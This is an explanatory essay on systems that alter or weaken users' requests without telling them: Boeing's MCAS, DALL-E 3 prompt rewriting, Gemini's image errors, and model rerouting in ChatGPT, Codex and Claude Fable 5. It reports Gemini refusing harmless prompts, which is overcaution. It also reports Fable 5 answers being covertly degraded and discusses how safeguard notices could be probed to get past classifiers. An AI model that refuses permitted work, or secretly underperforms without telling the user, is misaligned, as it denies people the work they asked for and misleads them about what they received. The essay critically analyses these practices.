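The 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, and their size and position changed how the aircraft handles. In one manoeuvre, a high-speed, tightening turn, the nose tended to pitch up. Airline pilots would not expect to fly this manoeuvre with passengers, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, could have refused to certify the aircraft over this. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to correct the problem. In January 2021, the company signed the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, accepting its detailed account of MCAS.

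MCAS tilts the whole horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. When pilots pull back on the control column, they move the elevators, hinged surfaces at the stabiliser's rear edge. Tilting the stabiliser can have a stronger effect than moving the elevators. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded that closer scrutiny by the FAA would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevators. If that happened, a pilot could pull back with full strength and still not raise the nose.

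In the original design, MCAS could act only in the high-speed turn, at roughly 60% to 80% of the speed of sound. Boeing later extended the speed range down to about 20%, which covered nearly all of a normal flight, including takeoff and landing.

MCAS acted when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was too high. The 737 MAX has two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor read too high, MCAS could push the nose down in level flight by tilting the stabiliser up to 2.5 degrees. If the pilots used their trim switches to raise the nose again, MCAS could push it back down after five seconds.

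Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea thirteen minutes after takeoff on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after takeoff on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading led MCAS to push the nose down, and the pilots could not regain control. Boeing later weakened MCAS and made it use both sensors (Fortune, 2024).

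### Why the pilots' manuals left MCAS out

Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move pilots from the previous 737 to the MAX cheaply. A group within the FAA decides how much extra training such a move requires. Pilots can finish "Level B" training in a few hours on a computer or tablet, but for "Level D" they have to travel to a full flight simulator, a machine that costs millions of dollars. One of Boeing's design goals was that the MAX would require no more than Level B.

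The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) traces the omission of MCAS to a 2013 strategy meeting. According to the minutes, the problem was that "every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost". Staff worried that presenting MCAS as new would lead to more certification work and training. They planned to use the name only inside the company and describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an older function that also adjusts the stabiliser automatically.

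Boeing has replied that the team decided to keep the name MCAS. The committee's staff point out that the same plan covered what to tell outsiders. They accept that calling MCAS an extension of Speed Trim was technically accurate, but argue that it obscured a function that was new to commercial aircraft. (Democratic staff wrote the report, and the committee's Republicans did not endorse it, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*.)

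In March 2016 the FAA agreed to Boeing's request to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual and training materials. That August the training group provisionally set the requirement at Level B, believing that MCAS could act only in the high-speed turn. In November Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX encountered MCAS at low speed in a simulator and wrote to a colleague, "I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Both men then knew that the training group had the wrong information, but neither corrected it. A week later the chief technical pilot asked the group to delete a reference to MCAS from its draft report, saying it operated "outside normal operating envelope", and he repeated the request in January. The final report, published in July 2017, determined what the manuals had to cover and did not mention MCAS.

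Boeing had disclosed the wider speed range to another part of the FAA, the staff who judged whether the aircraft was fit to fly. The international panel found that Boeing had spread information about MCAS across disconnected groups, which made its significance hard to recognise. A company can therefore disclose a change to a regulator and still leave the people who need the information without it. Before the first crash, most pilots did not know that MCAS existed, according to Michigan Public (2021).

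### The case for saying less

Each company had a respectable reason for its change. A phone that switches off without warning may do so when its owner needs an ambulance, and most people would accept slower apps to avoid that. A system that stops an aircraft from pitching up too far can prevent a stall, in which the wings lose lift. It would have been useless for Apple to ask owners for permission at every surge of current, or for Boeing to ask pilots in the middle of the turn, so the realistic option was standing consent or general disclosure.

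Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, also defended the short manual. He told Congress that the company aimed to include what pilots need, "so we don't add more information than what is useful for the pilots". He had a point, because too much information can be dangerous in a cockpit. After the crashes, American accident investigators made recommendations about how crews respond to several alerts at once (Ryan, 2026, *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*). Claude Code users who approve nearly every permission prompt show a milder form of the same problem.

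But pilots read manuals on the ground, where a few paragraphs would not have distracted them. The omission also made the pilots' job harder in the air. Indonesian investigators found that a crew unaware of MCAS might mistake it for Speed Trim, although MCAS moves the stabiliser faster. The 2013 minutes further weaken the argument because they record training and certification costs as the reason and do not mention confused pilots. A senior Boeing engineer told the committee in October 2019 that pilots wanted more information and that the company would add it.

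The committee's staff criticised Boeing, but wrote that it was difficult to know whether the company's removal of MCAS from the manuals and its silence about test results amounted to deliberate deception or poor judgement.

### The criminal case against Boeing

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training group about MCAS. The department agreed to defer prosecution for three years. Boeing admitted the facts and agreed to pay just over $2.5 billion, made up of a $243.6 million penalty, $1.77 billion for airlines and $500 million for victims' families. Prosecutors found that senior management had not facilitated the misconduct. A jury acquitted the former chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022.

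In May 2024 the department determined that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to build an adequate programme to prevent fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, rejected the plea agreement that December, according to the case history in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

Prosecutors changed course in 2025 and agreed to drop the charge against Boeing. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), the company admitted that its conduct violated the law. It owed another $243.6 million penalty and $444.5 million for the families, and had to invest at least $455 million in compliance, quality and safety. O'Connor dismissed the case on 6 November 2025. According to Insurance Journal (2026), he said he had no authority to reject the deal, although in his view it "fails to secure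 the necessary accountability".

Some families asked a federal appeals court to restore the charge. On 31 March, the Fifth Circuit held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that prosecutors had not violated the families' rights and that the court had no power to review the merits of the dismissal. The court declined in May to rehear the case, so Boeing has no conviction for the crime it admitted. According to Ryan, payments from the new fund were due to begin in September 2026. Each victim's estate gets an equal share of about $1.28 million.

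### Which failures the companies paid for

Four things can go wrong when a system changes an instruction to protect someone, and the two cases differ most on the first.

| Possible failure | Slowed iPhones | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| The change itself is faulty | Little evidence of this; shutdowns fell sharply | One bad sensor could set off repeated dives |
| Nobody discloses that such changes happen | Owners did not know until December 2017 | Most pilots did not know until after the first crash |
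| Nobody reports a particular change | A slowed phone gave no sign of the cause | No cockpit light showed that MCAS was acting |
| The user has no workable veto | No off switch until March 2018 | Pilots could cut power to the stabiliser motor, but had to identify the problem first |

Apple paid mainly because it had not made a general disclosure that it slowed phones. The French authority objected that Apple had not warned owners about the updates, and the states objected to concealment and misleading statements. Owners could not turn the slowing off, which made the omission more harmful but was not the legal ground in France. Neither settlement required Apple to stop slowing phones.

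The criminal charge against Boeing also concerned disclosure, specifically what two employees told one group of officials. Prosecutors did not charge the company with designing a dangerous system. The starting point for the fine was the $243.6 million Boeing had saved by avoiding simulator training, not the number of deaths.

In civil lawsuits over the design, Boeing accepted liability in 2021 to the families of those killed on the Ethiopian flight, admitting that it had produced an aircraft with an unsafe condition that was a cause of their losses. Juries in those cases decide only how much Boeing owes, and in August 2026 a Chicago jury awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations employee, according to CP24's *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim’s family* (2026).

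Official accounts differ on which failures mattered most. The Fifth Circuit attributes the crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with the changes to MCAS, which makes Boeing's failure to disclose them the main cause. The House committee's staff blame a chain of design errors, wrong assumptions about pilots and weak oversight. The second crash supports the staff's account. The Ethiopian aircraft crashed four months after Boeing sent airlines a message about MCAS on 10 November 2018. Its crew cut power to the stabiliser motor but then could not turn the stabiliser back by hand against the force of the air.

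Better manuals and simulator training might still have saved both flights, since a crew that recognises the problem at once has more time to respond and a slower aircraft to control. But the margin was small. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and he judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not share this finding with the FAA or its customers.

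A plain warning and an off switch would have addressed most of the complaints about the iPhone. MCAS needed a second sensor. It also needed a limit on how often it could act, because each time the pilots raised the nose, their correction held for only about five seconds. These remedies also apply to a guard that revises an agent's plan on the output of a single classifier, especially if it can make the same revision again after the user has reversed it.

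## Image generators that rewrite the user's prompt

Some image generators change the user's command itself, whereas Apple's and Boeing's software changed how a product carried out a command. A user types a description of a picture, called a prompt, and a language model rewrites it before a second model draws the picture. The user then judges the picture, possibly without ever having read the rewritten prompt.

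The best-documented case is DALL-E 3, an image model that OpenAI released in 2023 and retired in May 2026.

### Why OpenAI rewrote prompts for DALL-E 3

People who used DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT described the picture they wanted to GPT-4, OpenAI's language model at the time, which then wrote the prompt for the image model. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), a report on the model's risks and safeguards, gives several reasons for this. Vague requests tend to produce dull pictures, so GPT-4 filled in details. It also removed the names of public figures and described branded objects in generic terms, to keep prompts within OpenAI's rules. In an early trial, the people in the pictures were mostly white, young and female, so OpenAI had ChatGPT add more varied descriptions of people.

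One of OpenAI's test prompts described the North Korean leader Kim Jong-un on a beach in Hawaii, wearing a floral shirt and shorts and playing a ukulele. The rewritten prompt kept the beach, the clothes and the ukulele but replaced Kim's name with "a political leader", so a user who wanted a joke about Kim would get a picture of someone else.

The swap did not always work as OpenAI intended, because an early version of DALL-E 3 sometimes drew recognisable public figures when the prompt named nobody. OpenAI added refusals, a longer list of blocked names and a check on finished images. It then ran 500 prompts from the trial that were especially likely to produce a public figure. The system refused 62.8% of them, drew a public figure for 0.7%, and produced a picture without one for the remaining 36.5%. Some of the prompts in that last group may not have asked for a public figure, but where one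 did, the system altered the request instead of refusing it.

If a classifier flagged an image as sexually suggestive, another safeguard sent the same prompt back to DALL-E 3 with a setting that steered the next attempt away from such content. A user could not have detected this by comparing the two prompts.

OpenAI acknowledged that rewriting a prompt could change its meaning, introduce new biases and go against the user's preferences. In one of its examples, the rewriter added human diversity to a scene of tiny potato kings in a palace made of potatoes by including "a middle-aged Filipino man with tan skin and curly dark hair".

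### Who could see the rewritten prompt

Developers who built DALL-E 3 into their own software received the rewritten prompt along with the picture, in a field named "revised_prompt". OpenAI explained in its documentation, quoted in the developer forum post *Dalle-3 is unusable via API*, that the system rewrote prompts for safety and to add detail, and that developers could not turn this off. It suggested adding a request to use the prompt unchanged. In another post, *API Image Generation in Dall-E-3 changes my original prompt without my permission*, a developer reported trying "Do not revise my prompt" and still getting a revised prompt. Developers therefore had general disclosure and specific notice of each rewrite, but the notice came after the picture was made, and they had no reliable way to veto the change.

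Ordinary ChatGPT users could also read the rewritten prompt by clicking on the picture, as Willison (2023) describes in *Now add a walrus*. But another user discovered the rewriting in January 2024 only from the name of a file they were saving, as they explain in *Question regarding prompt-text used in Dall-e through ChatGPT*. They had asked for Axe, a character in the game Dota 2. The file name, which was cut off, described "a large, muscular, red-skinned warrior", and nothing in it showed that the prompt had been changed.

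OpenAI's disclosure now depends on how a developer reaches its image models. One route is through a language model that can call an image generator as a tool. According to OpenAI's guide to this tool, the language model automatically revises the prompt "for improved performance" and returns the revised version. The guide's sample request is for a "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf", which doesn't make clear whether the cat or the otter has the scarf. The revised prompt gives the scarf to the otter, describes both animals as "cute and friendly", and specifies a "warm, heartwarming style". The choice about the scarf resolves a real ambiguity, though perhaps wrongly. The other changes are stylistic additions that weren't in the request, and they would spoil the picture for someone illustrating a grim fable.

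The other route sends the prompt straight to the image service. OpenAI's *Images*, the service's reference page, lists a field for the revised prompt but says that current models do not return it. The page doesn't say whether those models receive a revised prompt, so a developer can't tell from the missing field whether anything changed. xAI's documentation for its own image tool is clearer. It says that the language model writes the image prompt, and it directs developers who already have an exact prompt to a separate service, which lets them avoid the rewriter.

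In both routes, OpenAI discloses the revised prompt to developers, so a person using an app sees it only if the app displays it.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) lists refusals and blocks among the model's safeguards, but not rewriting. OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures and ran them through the whole system. The larger of the two models blocked 21.9% of the prompts, let a forbidden picture through for 1.09%, and produced an acceptable picture for the other 77.0%. The card doesn't explain how these prompts led to acceptable pictures. The language model may have softened the prompts, or the image model may have drawn them mildly. Either way, people who made such requests would often get something milder than they had asked for.

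Even rare mistakes in rewriting prompts can affect many images. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people create 4 billion images a week with the company's products. If unwanted rewriting spoiled one in a thousand, that would be 4 million a week.

### Google's Gemini pictures

Gizmodo (2024) reported that in February 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini drew Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and appeared to refuse requests for pictures of white people. Google had launched the image feature three weeks earlier. The company stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people on 22 February, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

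The next day Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, named two causes in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts. Raghavan wrote of "tuning" and did not mention rewritten prompts. The incident therefore shows what a hidden adjustment can do, but it does not establish that Google made the adjustment by rewriting prompts.

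Google promised to test the feature extensively before letting it generate pictures of people again. Raghavan also said that a request for football players could reasonably return a mix of people, but a request for a particular kind of person, or for people in a historical setting, should return an accurate picture.

Most of the anger was about what the pictures showed. A picture of a Black Nazi soldier is wrong for a history lesson, even with a caption explaining that the prompt was changed.

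Secrecy is a separate objection, and it applies even to changes that most users would welcome. Another of OpenAI's test prompts for DALL-E 3 was "A portrait of a veterinarian". The prompt doesn't specify a race, sex or age, and without rewriting, DALL-E 3 tended to draw young white women. Adding variety doesn't contradict the request, and few users would object to it. But a researcher who used that prompt to test whether image models stereotype vets, and who didn't know about the rewriting, would credit the image model with variety that the rewriter added.

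The Decoder's *Prompt transformation makes ChatGPT OpenAI's covert moderator for DALL-E 3* objected on these grounds, calling the arrangement "essentially a stealth moderation system".

Both objections apply to the Kim Jong-un prompt. The user doesn't get the picture they asked for and may not find out why. A notice would solve only the second problem, but it would make the first much easier to live with, since the user could stop rewording the request and try another tool.

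People noticed Gemini's errors quickly because anyone could see that the pictures were wrong. Users have much less reason to suspect that the system changed their prompt when a picture is slightly too cheerful or has one extra object.

### An experiment with hidden rewriting

In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) measured how much these less obvious changes worsened users' results. They recruited people online in December 2023, and 1,893 completed the study properly. Each saw one of 15 target pictures and had 25 minutes to copy it as closely as possible by writing at least ten prompts. Participants earned $4, and those whose best picture was in the top fifth earned another $8.

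The researchers randomly assigned participants to DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 rewriting every prompt. OpenAI's service always applied the rewriting, so for the group using DALL-E 3 without it, the researchers put a hidden instruction before each prompt telling GPT-4 to leave the prompt unchanged. This prevented most of the rewriting, but not all. No participants knew that the system might change their words.

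To score a picture, the researchers used CLIP, a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers representing its content and appearance. They then computed the cosine similarity between the list for the participant's picture, $a$, and the list for the target, $b$:

$$\text{similarity}=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}.$$

The score rises towards 1 as the two lists become more alike. The same prompt can produce different pictures, so the researchers generated ten for each prompt and averaged the scores.

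DALL-E 3 without rewriting scored 0.0164 higher than DALL-E 2. With rewriting, its lead was only 0.0069. Rewriting therefore removed

$$1-\frac{0.0069}{0.0164}\approx 58\%$$

of the better model's gain, with a 95% confidence interval of 40% to 76%. The gain was modest to begin with, at about a fifth of a standard deviation, so the loss from rewriting was about a tenth. But OpenAI had introduced the rewriting partly to improve pictures, and here it made them worse. Since the comparison group still had some rewriting, the true cost may be a little higher.

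When Jahani and colleagues read the rewritten prompts, they found that GPT-4 had often added irrelevant details or subtly changed the meaning. Participants could see the target picture, but GPT-4 had only their words. Suppose the target is a bare wooden chair beside a window. A participant types "wooden chair by a window", and the rewriter adds morning light and a sleeping cat. Both additions make the copy worse. Someone who typed the same words for a birthday card might be delighted with the cat. As in the backup example, the wording alone isn't enough to distinguish these two users.

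Microsoft's *What is prompt transformation?*, written for customers who used DALL-E 3 through its cloud service, describes the rewriting as adding quality and diversity "while maintaining intent". The experiment suggests that the claim about intent is optimistic, at least for people with a precise result in mind.

Hidden rewriting may also make it harder for users to learn how to write prompts. Jahani and colleagues took prompts that participants had written for DALL-E 2 and ran them on DALL-E 3. Scores rose by 0.0084, about half the full gain. The other half came from participants adapting to the better model, for example by writing prompts that were 24% longer. They adapted by trial and error, changing a phrase and looking at the result. The researchers warn that rewriting can interfere with this process. If a rewriter also changes the prompt each time, the user can't be sure which change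 made the difference.

The study is limited as evidence about consent. Participants were copying a picture, so any unrequested detail was likely to hurt, and the researchers accept that automatic rewriting may help in other settings. No group was told about the rewriting, so the results also can't show how much of the loss a notice would have prevented. I expect a notice would help with the learning problem, since a participant who could read the revised prompt would see that a cat had been added. It would do less about the additions themselves unless the participant could also reject them.

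A system that doesn't know the user's aim can ask about it. According to OpenAI's current help page for images in ChatGPT, ChatGPT may ask follow-up questions about details such as the visual style when a user starts from a template. The user then supplies the details that rewriting would otherwise add.

### Text added to a user's message

Companies also alter prompts for text models, and prompt modification was one of the first safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In a milder practice, the company adds its own text to the prompt without changing the user's words.

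Anthropic publishes the standing instructions that Claude receives in its own apps. In those for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two models from 2025, Anthropic explains that Claude may forget its instructions during a long conversation, so Anthropic may add reminders to the end of the person's message. It tells Claude to follow the reminders if they are relevant and otherwise to continue as normal.

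Publishing this discloses the practice in general terms, which is more than many companies do. The passage contains no instruction for Claude to hide or mention the reminders. A user whose conversation changes in tone after two hours could look up the practice, but would get no notice that a reminder had just arrived.

Ordering the model to keep an addition secret would be more serious. A user who wonders about the change could otherwise ask whether the model received anything besides their message, and might get an honest answer. Under such an order, the model has to evade the question or lie, so asking no longer protects the user. People have posted conversations in which a chatbot seems to reveal such an order, but these are weak evidence because a model can invent instructions it never received and repeat them consistently under further questioning. A company could settle the matter by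 publishing the exact text of every reminder it inserts.

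## Requests rerouted or weakened: ChatGPT, Codex and Claude Fable 5

An AI company can change what a user gets without changing the user's words, by sending the request to a different model or by making the chosen model worse at the task. OpenAI has rerouted requests in ChatGPT and in its coding agent, Codex. In Claude Fable 5, Anthropic both rerouted requests and weakened the model's responses, and at first it hid the weakening from users.

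### ChatGPT's switch for sensitive conversations

On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. Reasoning models spend longer working out an answer. A week before the announcement, the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide had sued the company over his conversations with ChatGPT.

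Late that month, paying users who had picked GPT-4o, an older model that many of them liked for its warmth, noticed that some replies read differently. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then said on X that OpenAI was testing the new routing. The system judged each message separately, any switch was temporary, and ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked.

Users could therefore read about the routing in a blog post, but could find out which model had answered a particular message only by asking. Asking is unreliable when the routing can change with every message. Suppose a user writes about a funeral, gets an oddly formal reply and types "Which model are you?" That question isn't sensitive, so the system may send it to GPT-4o. GPT-4o could truthfully give its own name, and the user might wrongly conclude that it had also written the earlier reply.

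Many users complained that even mild emotion triggered the switch, and argued that paying adults should get the model they had picked. OpenAI kept the routing, but in October it began sending these messages to a faster model that it had updated to handle distress better. ChatGPT still named the active model only when asked. In February 2026, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

There is a good case for switching models without consent when someone may be in danger, since nobody in a crisis should have to approve a change of software. That doesn't explain why the reply carried no prominent label. A label would need careful wording, because it might make a distressed person feel that a machine had diagnosed them. But that concern was no reason to withhold the label from the many users whom the system flagged by mistake.

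### Codex and cybersecurity requests

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company rated "High" for cybersecurity capability under its own risk framework. When OpenAI's systems flagged a request as a possible cybersecurity risk, they sent it to an older model, GPT-5.2. Security professionals could apply for "trusted access" to avoid the rerouting.

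OpenAI disclosed the routing in general terms, but Codex at first showed no notice when it happened. Some programmers learned from technical logs that GPT-5.2 had produced replies they had requested from GPT-5.3-Codex. They complained that they had been rerouted while doing ordinary programming.

The company then added a warning to Codex that tells users the system has flagged them for possible high-risk activity, names the fallback model and explains how to apply for trusted access. Software built on Codex can also receive an event that gives the original model, the replacement and the reason. This is most of what a useful record should contain, and users get it while the work is still going on.

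### What Anthropic built into Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 but has more safeguards. Only vetted organisations can use Mythos 5. Anthropic said in its launch post that classifiers would detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as "distillation", the large-scale extraction of a model's abilities to train a competitor. Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, would answer those requests, and users would be told every time.

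Anthropic deliberately made these classifiers broad so that it could release the model sooner. Most biology and chemistry requests, including harmless ones, were sent to Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and argued that an answer from Opus was far better than a refusal.

Anthropic described a fourth safeguard, for requests about developing frontier AI models, only in the model's 319-page system card, not in the launch post. The card's examples included the systems that train large models and the design of chips for machine learning. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) drew attention to the passage on launch day.

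For these requests, Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would limit how useful the answer was. Willison (2026), linking to Ready's post under the same title, quotes the card's statement that the safeguards "will not be visible to the user". It named three possible methods:

- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives, so the model works on a request that the user did not write.
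- A steering vector is a list of numbers, $v$, that the company adds to the model's internal state, $h$, while it works, giving $h' = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets how hard the addition pushes the answer in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of the model's weights, or a few added ones, and can produce a version that is worse at one kind of task without retraining the whole model.

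The method affects what a useful notice could contain. A company can show users a modified prompt, as OpenAI did with DALL-E 3. A steering vector is a long list of numbers that would mean nothing to them, so Anthropic would have had to describe its effect, for example by stating that the answer was less complete than Fable 5 could have made it.

Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The first number sounds tiny, but the second implies that the affected organisations could have met the safeguard often. If they sent an average amount of traffic and accounted for all the alterations, then at least

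$$\frac{0.03\%}{0.1\%}=30\%$$

of their requests would have been weakened. If they sent ten times the average, the figure would still be at least 3%.

Anthropic said it worried that Fable 5 could help other developers build dangerous systems without adequate safeguards. Its terms of service already forbade using Claude to build competing models, but that rule would not stop the developers most willing to break it. Anthropic later clarified that it was mainly concerned about foreign adversaries, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz's detailed review of the card.

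The same card lists a model "undermining R&D within other high-resource AI developers" as a route to serious harm. That entry concerns a model acting on its own initiative, while the safeguard was a deliberate company policy with a limited purpose. But in either case, an affected developer would have received plausible help that was worse than it looked. Mowshowitz also notes this tension.

### The criticism and the reversal

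Anthropic disclosed the policy in general terms in a 319-page report but did not notify users when it weakened a specific answer. Hardly any programmers would read the report before asking for help with code, and those who did would still not know which answers the company had weakened. The disclosure was still important because it allowed outsiders to object to the policy within hours of its publication.

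Ready runs a small travel application and had trained his own models to rank its search results. He objected that if Claude gave him bad advice on that work, he could not tell whether the model had made a mistake, the problem was unsolvable or a hidden restriction had taken effect. The card didn't clearly define "frontier" development, and ordinary software companies now commonly use techniques that only leading laboratories once used. Anthropic's estimates suggest that Ready was unlikely to be affected, but he had no way to confirm this for any particular answer.

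Other critics objected to the restriction itself. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, who argued that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging others. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, complained that scientists applying AI to cancer or Alzheimer's disease would get worse help with the AI part of their work. Telling users about the restriction would not have resolved either objection. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called the policy "secret sabotage" and warned that it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly.

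Goldman reported on 10 June that Anthropic had decided to make the safeguards visible. The company apologised and admitted it had made "the wrong tradeoff", but it kept the restriction. Flagged requests would now openly fall back to Opus 4.8, as flagged biology and cybersecurity requests already did. This addressed the objection to secrecy but not Howard's objection to unequal access.

The card disclosed the original restriction and specified that requests would not fall back to another model. Some coverage got this wrong, including Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*, which reported that the restriction had been undocumented and had quietly rerouted requests to a lesser model. The difference matters to users because a rerouted request at least gets the other model's best answer.

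Anthropic changed both the safeguards and their description, according to a changelog entry dated 11 June in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5. The original wording is no longer in the main text and is now found mainly in critics' quotations.

### Does a notice help people get past a guard?

Anthropic said it hid the safeguards because "visible safeguards can be probed", in an explanation that Mowshowitz quotes in full. If a notice appears each time the classifier flags a request, someone who wants forbidden help can use many of these notices to learn the classifier's limits. To allow for this, the company has to make a visible safeguard broader, so it also catches more innocent requests. A hidden safeguard gives senders no notice, so it can be much narrower.

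Anthropic presented secrecy as a benefit to ordinary users, because fewer of them would be affected. Mowshowitz accepts that this was the real reasoning, and thinks the hidden design was the friendliest one judged only by the answers people received. He still considers it unacceptable, because people who know a company may secretly change their answers will start to doubt the unchanged ones too.

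Anthropic's figure of 0.03% means 300 hidden alterations per million requests. Mowshowitz supposes that a visible safeguard would affect ten times as many, or 3,000, but that secrecy could make users worry about 3% of requests, or 30,000, almost all of them unaltered.

Let $c$ be the cost to a user of one weakened or rerouted answer, and $d$ the cost of one unfounded doubt. The hidden design then costs users roughly $300c + 30{,}000d$, and the visible one costs them $3{,}000c$. The hidden design is worse when

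$$30{,}000d > 2{,}700c,\quad\text{or}\quad d > 0.09c.$$

On these figures, the visible design is better if doubting a sound answer harms a user more than about a tenth as much as getting a downgraded one. The harm is well above that level if a programmer spends an afternoon rechecking good advice, and below it if they carry on without rechecking.

The result depends heavily on the 3%, which is Mowshowitz's hypothetical and which nobody has measured. If users doubted only 5,000 requests per million, each doubt would have to do more than half as much harm as a real downgrade for the result to hold. On the other hand, the calculation treats hidden and visible downgrades as equally harmful. A hidden one is probably worse, because the user doesn't know to try another tool.

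Mowshowitz reports that many people on Twitter confidently claimed the true rate must be far above 0.03%. They could not check, and Anthropic could not easily reassure them.

The calculation also leaves out the harm that the safeguard is meant to prevent. If visible notices let one determined adversary build a dangerous system, saving users a lot of time would not make up for it. Anthropic's worry about probing therefore needs a separate answer.

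Probing the classifier leaves a record. Anthropic requires permission to keep all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. An account that sends dozens of variations on the same flagged request should stand out from one that triggers the classifier by accident. The company can also act against the account instead of altering the answer, and Mowshowitz suggests banning offenders or allowing only approved customers.

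A delayed notice might be a reasonable compromise. A weekly list of flagged requests would barely help someone testing the classifier minute by minute, but an honest developer would learn about weakened advice within a week instead of building on it for months. The list would come too late for work that depends on the answer the same day. Neither Anthropic nor Mowshowitz discusses this option.

Hidden weakening may be less likely to mislead the large rival laboratories that most worried Anthropic than to mislead small companies. A laboratory with hundreds of engineers tests advice before spending millions on it, so it would have a fair chance of noticing that the advice was poor. A small company is more likely to take the advice on trust.

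Mowshowitz also cautions the critics that every AI company trains its models to hold back on some subjects, often in ways that users can't see and the company doesn't fully understand. He concludes that people who objected to Fable 5 on principle were arguing about degree. But Anthropic's safeguard would have differed from such training by singling out particular requests and changing how the model handled them. A tendency from training is part of the model that everyone gets, and outsiders can test for it.

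### What users see now

Since the reversal, the same rules have covered AI development, biology and cybersecurity. According to the revised card, what happens to a flagged request depends on how the user accesses Fable 5.

| Where the request comes from | What happens | Who is told |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps | An Opus model answers automatically | The app tells the user which model handled the request |
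| The Messages API, through which developers connect their own software to Claude | Anthropic blocks the request, unless the developer has opted in to a fallback | The developer's software receives a reason with a category, or a record of the fallback |
| Some other Claude interfaces | An Opus model answers automatically, and nobody can switch this off | The system issues a "session event" each time |

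The API gives the principal the most control because its default is a refusal. A developer who opts in to the fallback gives standing consent to a clearly described class of changes and still gets notice of each one. The developer's customers, however, learn about a fallback only if the developer tells them.

App users are notified but get no choice beforehand. They can report a mistake with a thumbs-down, and Anthropic set up an appeal form for API requests, but neither gives users the answer they wanted at the time. A session event is less useful than a message on the screen, because a program can log the event without anyone reading it.

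### What a fallback costs

Terminal-Bench 2.1 tests how well models complete 89 programming tasks by typing commands. Anthropic ran each task five times. A classifier interrupted 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, or about 93 of 445, and Opus 4.8 did the rest of the task. Mythos 5, without the safeguards, scored 88.0%, Fable 5 scored 84.3%, and Opus 4.8 on its own scored 82.7%.

The safeguards therefore appear to have cost 3.7 points, which is most of the advantage that the newer model had over the older one. If the whole loss came from the interrupted trials, the score in those trials fell by about

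$$\frac{3.7}{0.209}\approx 18\text{ points}.$$

That is much more than the 5.3 points separating Mythos 5 from Opus 4.8 overall. The interrupted tasks may have been especially hard for Opus, or switching models halfway through may itself hurt performance. With only 89 tasks, chance could also explain some of the gap.

The effect of fallbacks varies with the work. On SWE-bench Pro, a test that uses problems from real software projects, Fable 5 scored 80.0% and Mythos 5 scored 80.3%. A user who reads that fewer than 5% of sessions involve a fallback could badly overestimate or underestimate how often fallbacks will affect them. Most people will never notice one, while someone whose work resembles Terminal-Bench may encounter one in every five tasks.

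The timing of the notice also matters, because in this test the fallback lasts for the rest of the task. A user who is told when the switch happens can stop and rephrase the task, or accept a less capable assistant for the remaining hours. A notice at the end would only help explain a disappointing result.

### The model's own concerns

Anthropic interviews its models about their circumstances because it thinks their welfare might matter. Section 7.6 of the revised card describes two concerns about the hidden safeguards.

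Early prototypes of the safeguards made Mythos 5 fail repeatedly in its reasoning, and Anthropic observed what looked like distress in the model. Anthropic tracked this through outward signs and probes of the model's internal state. The released version did not increase these signs compared with the model without safeguards.

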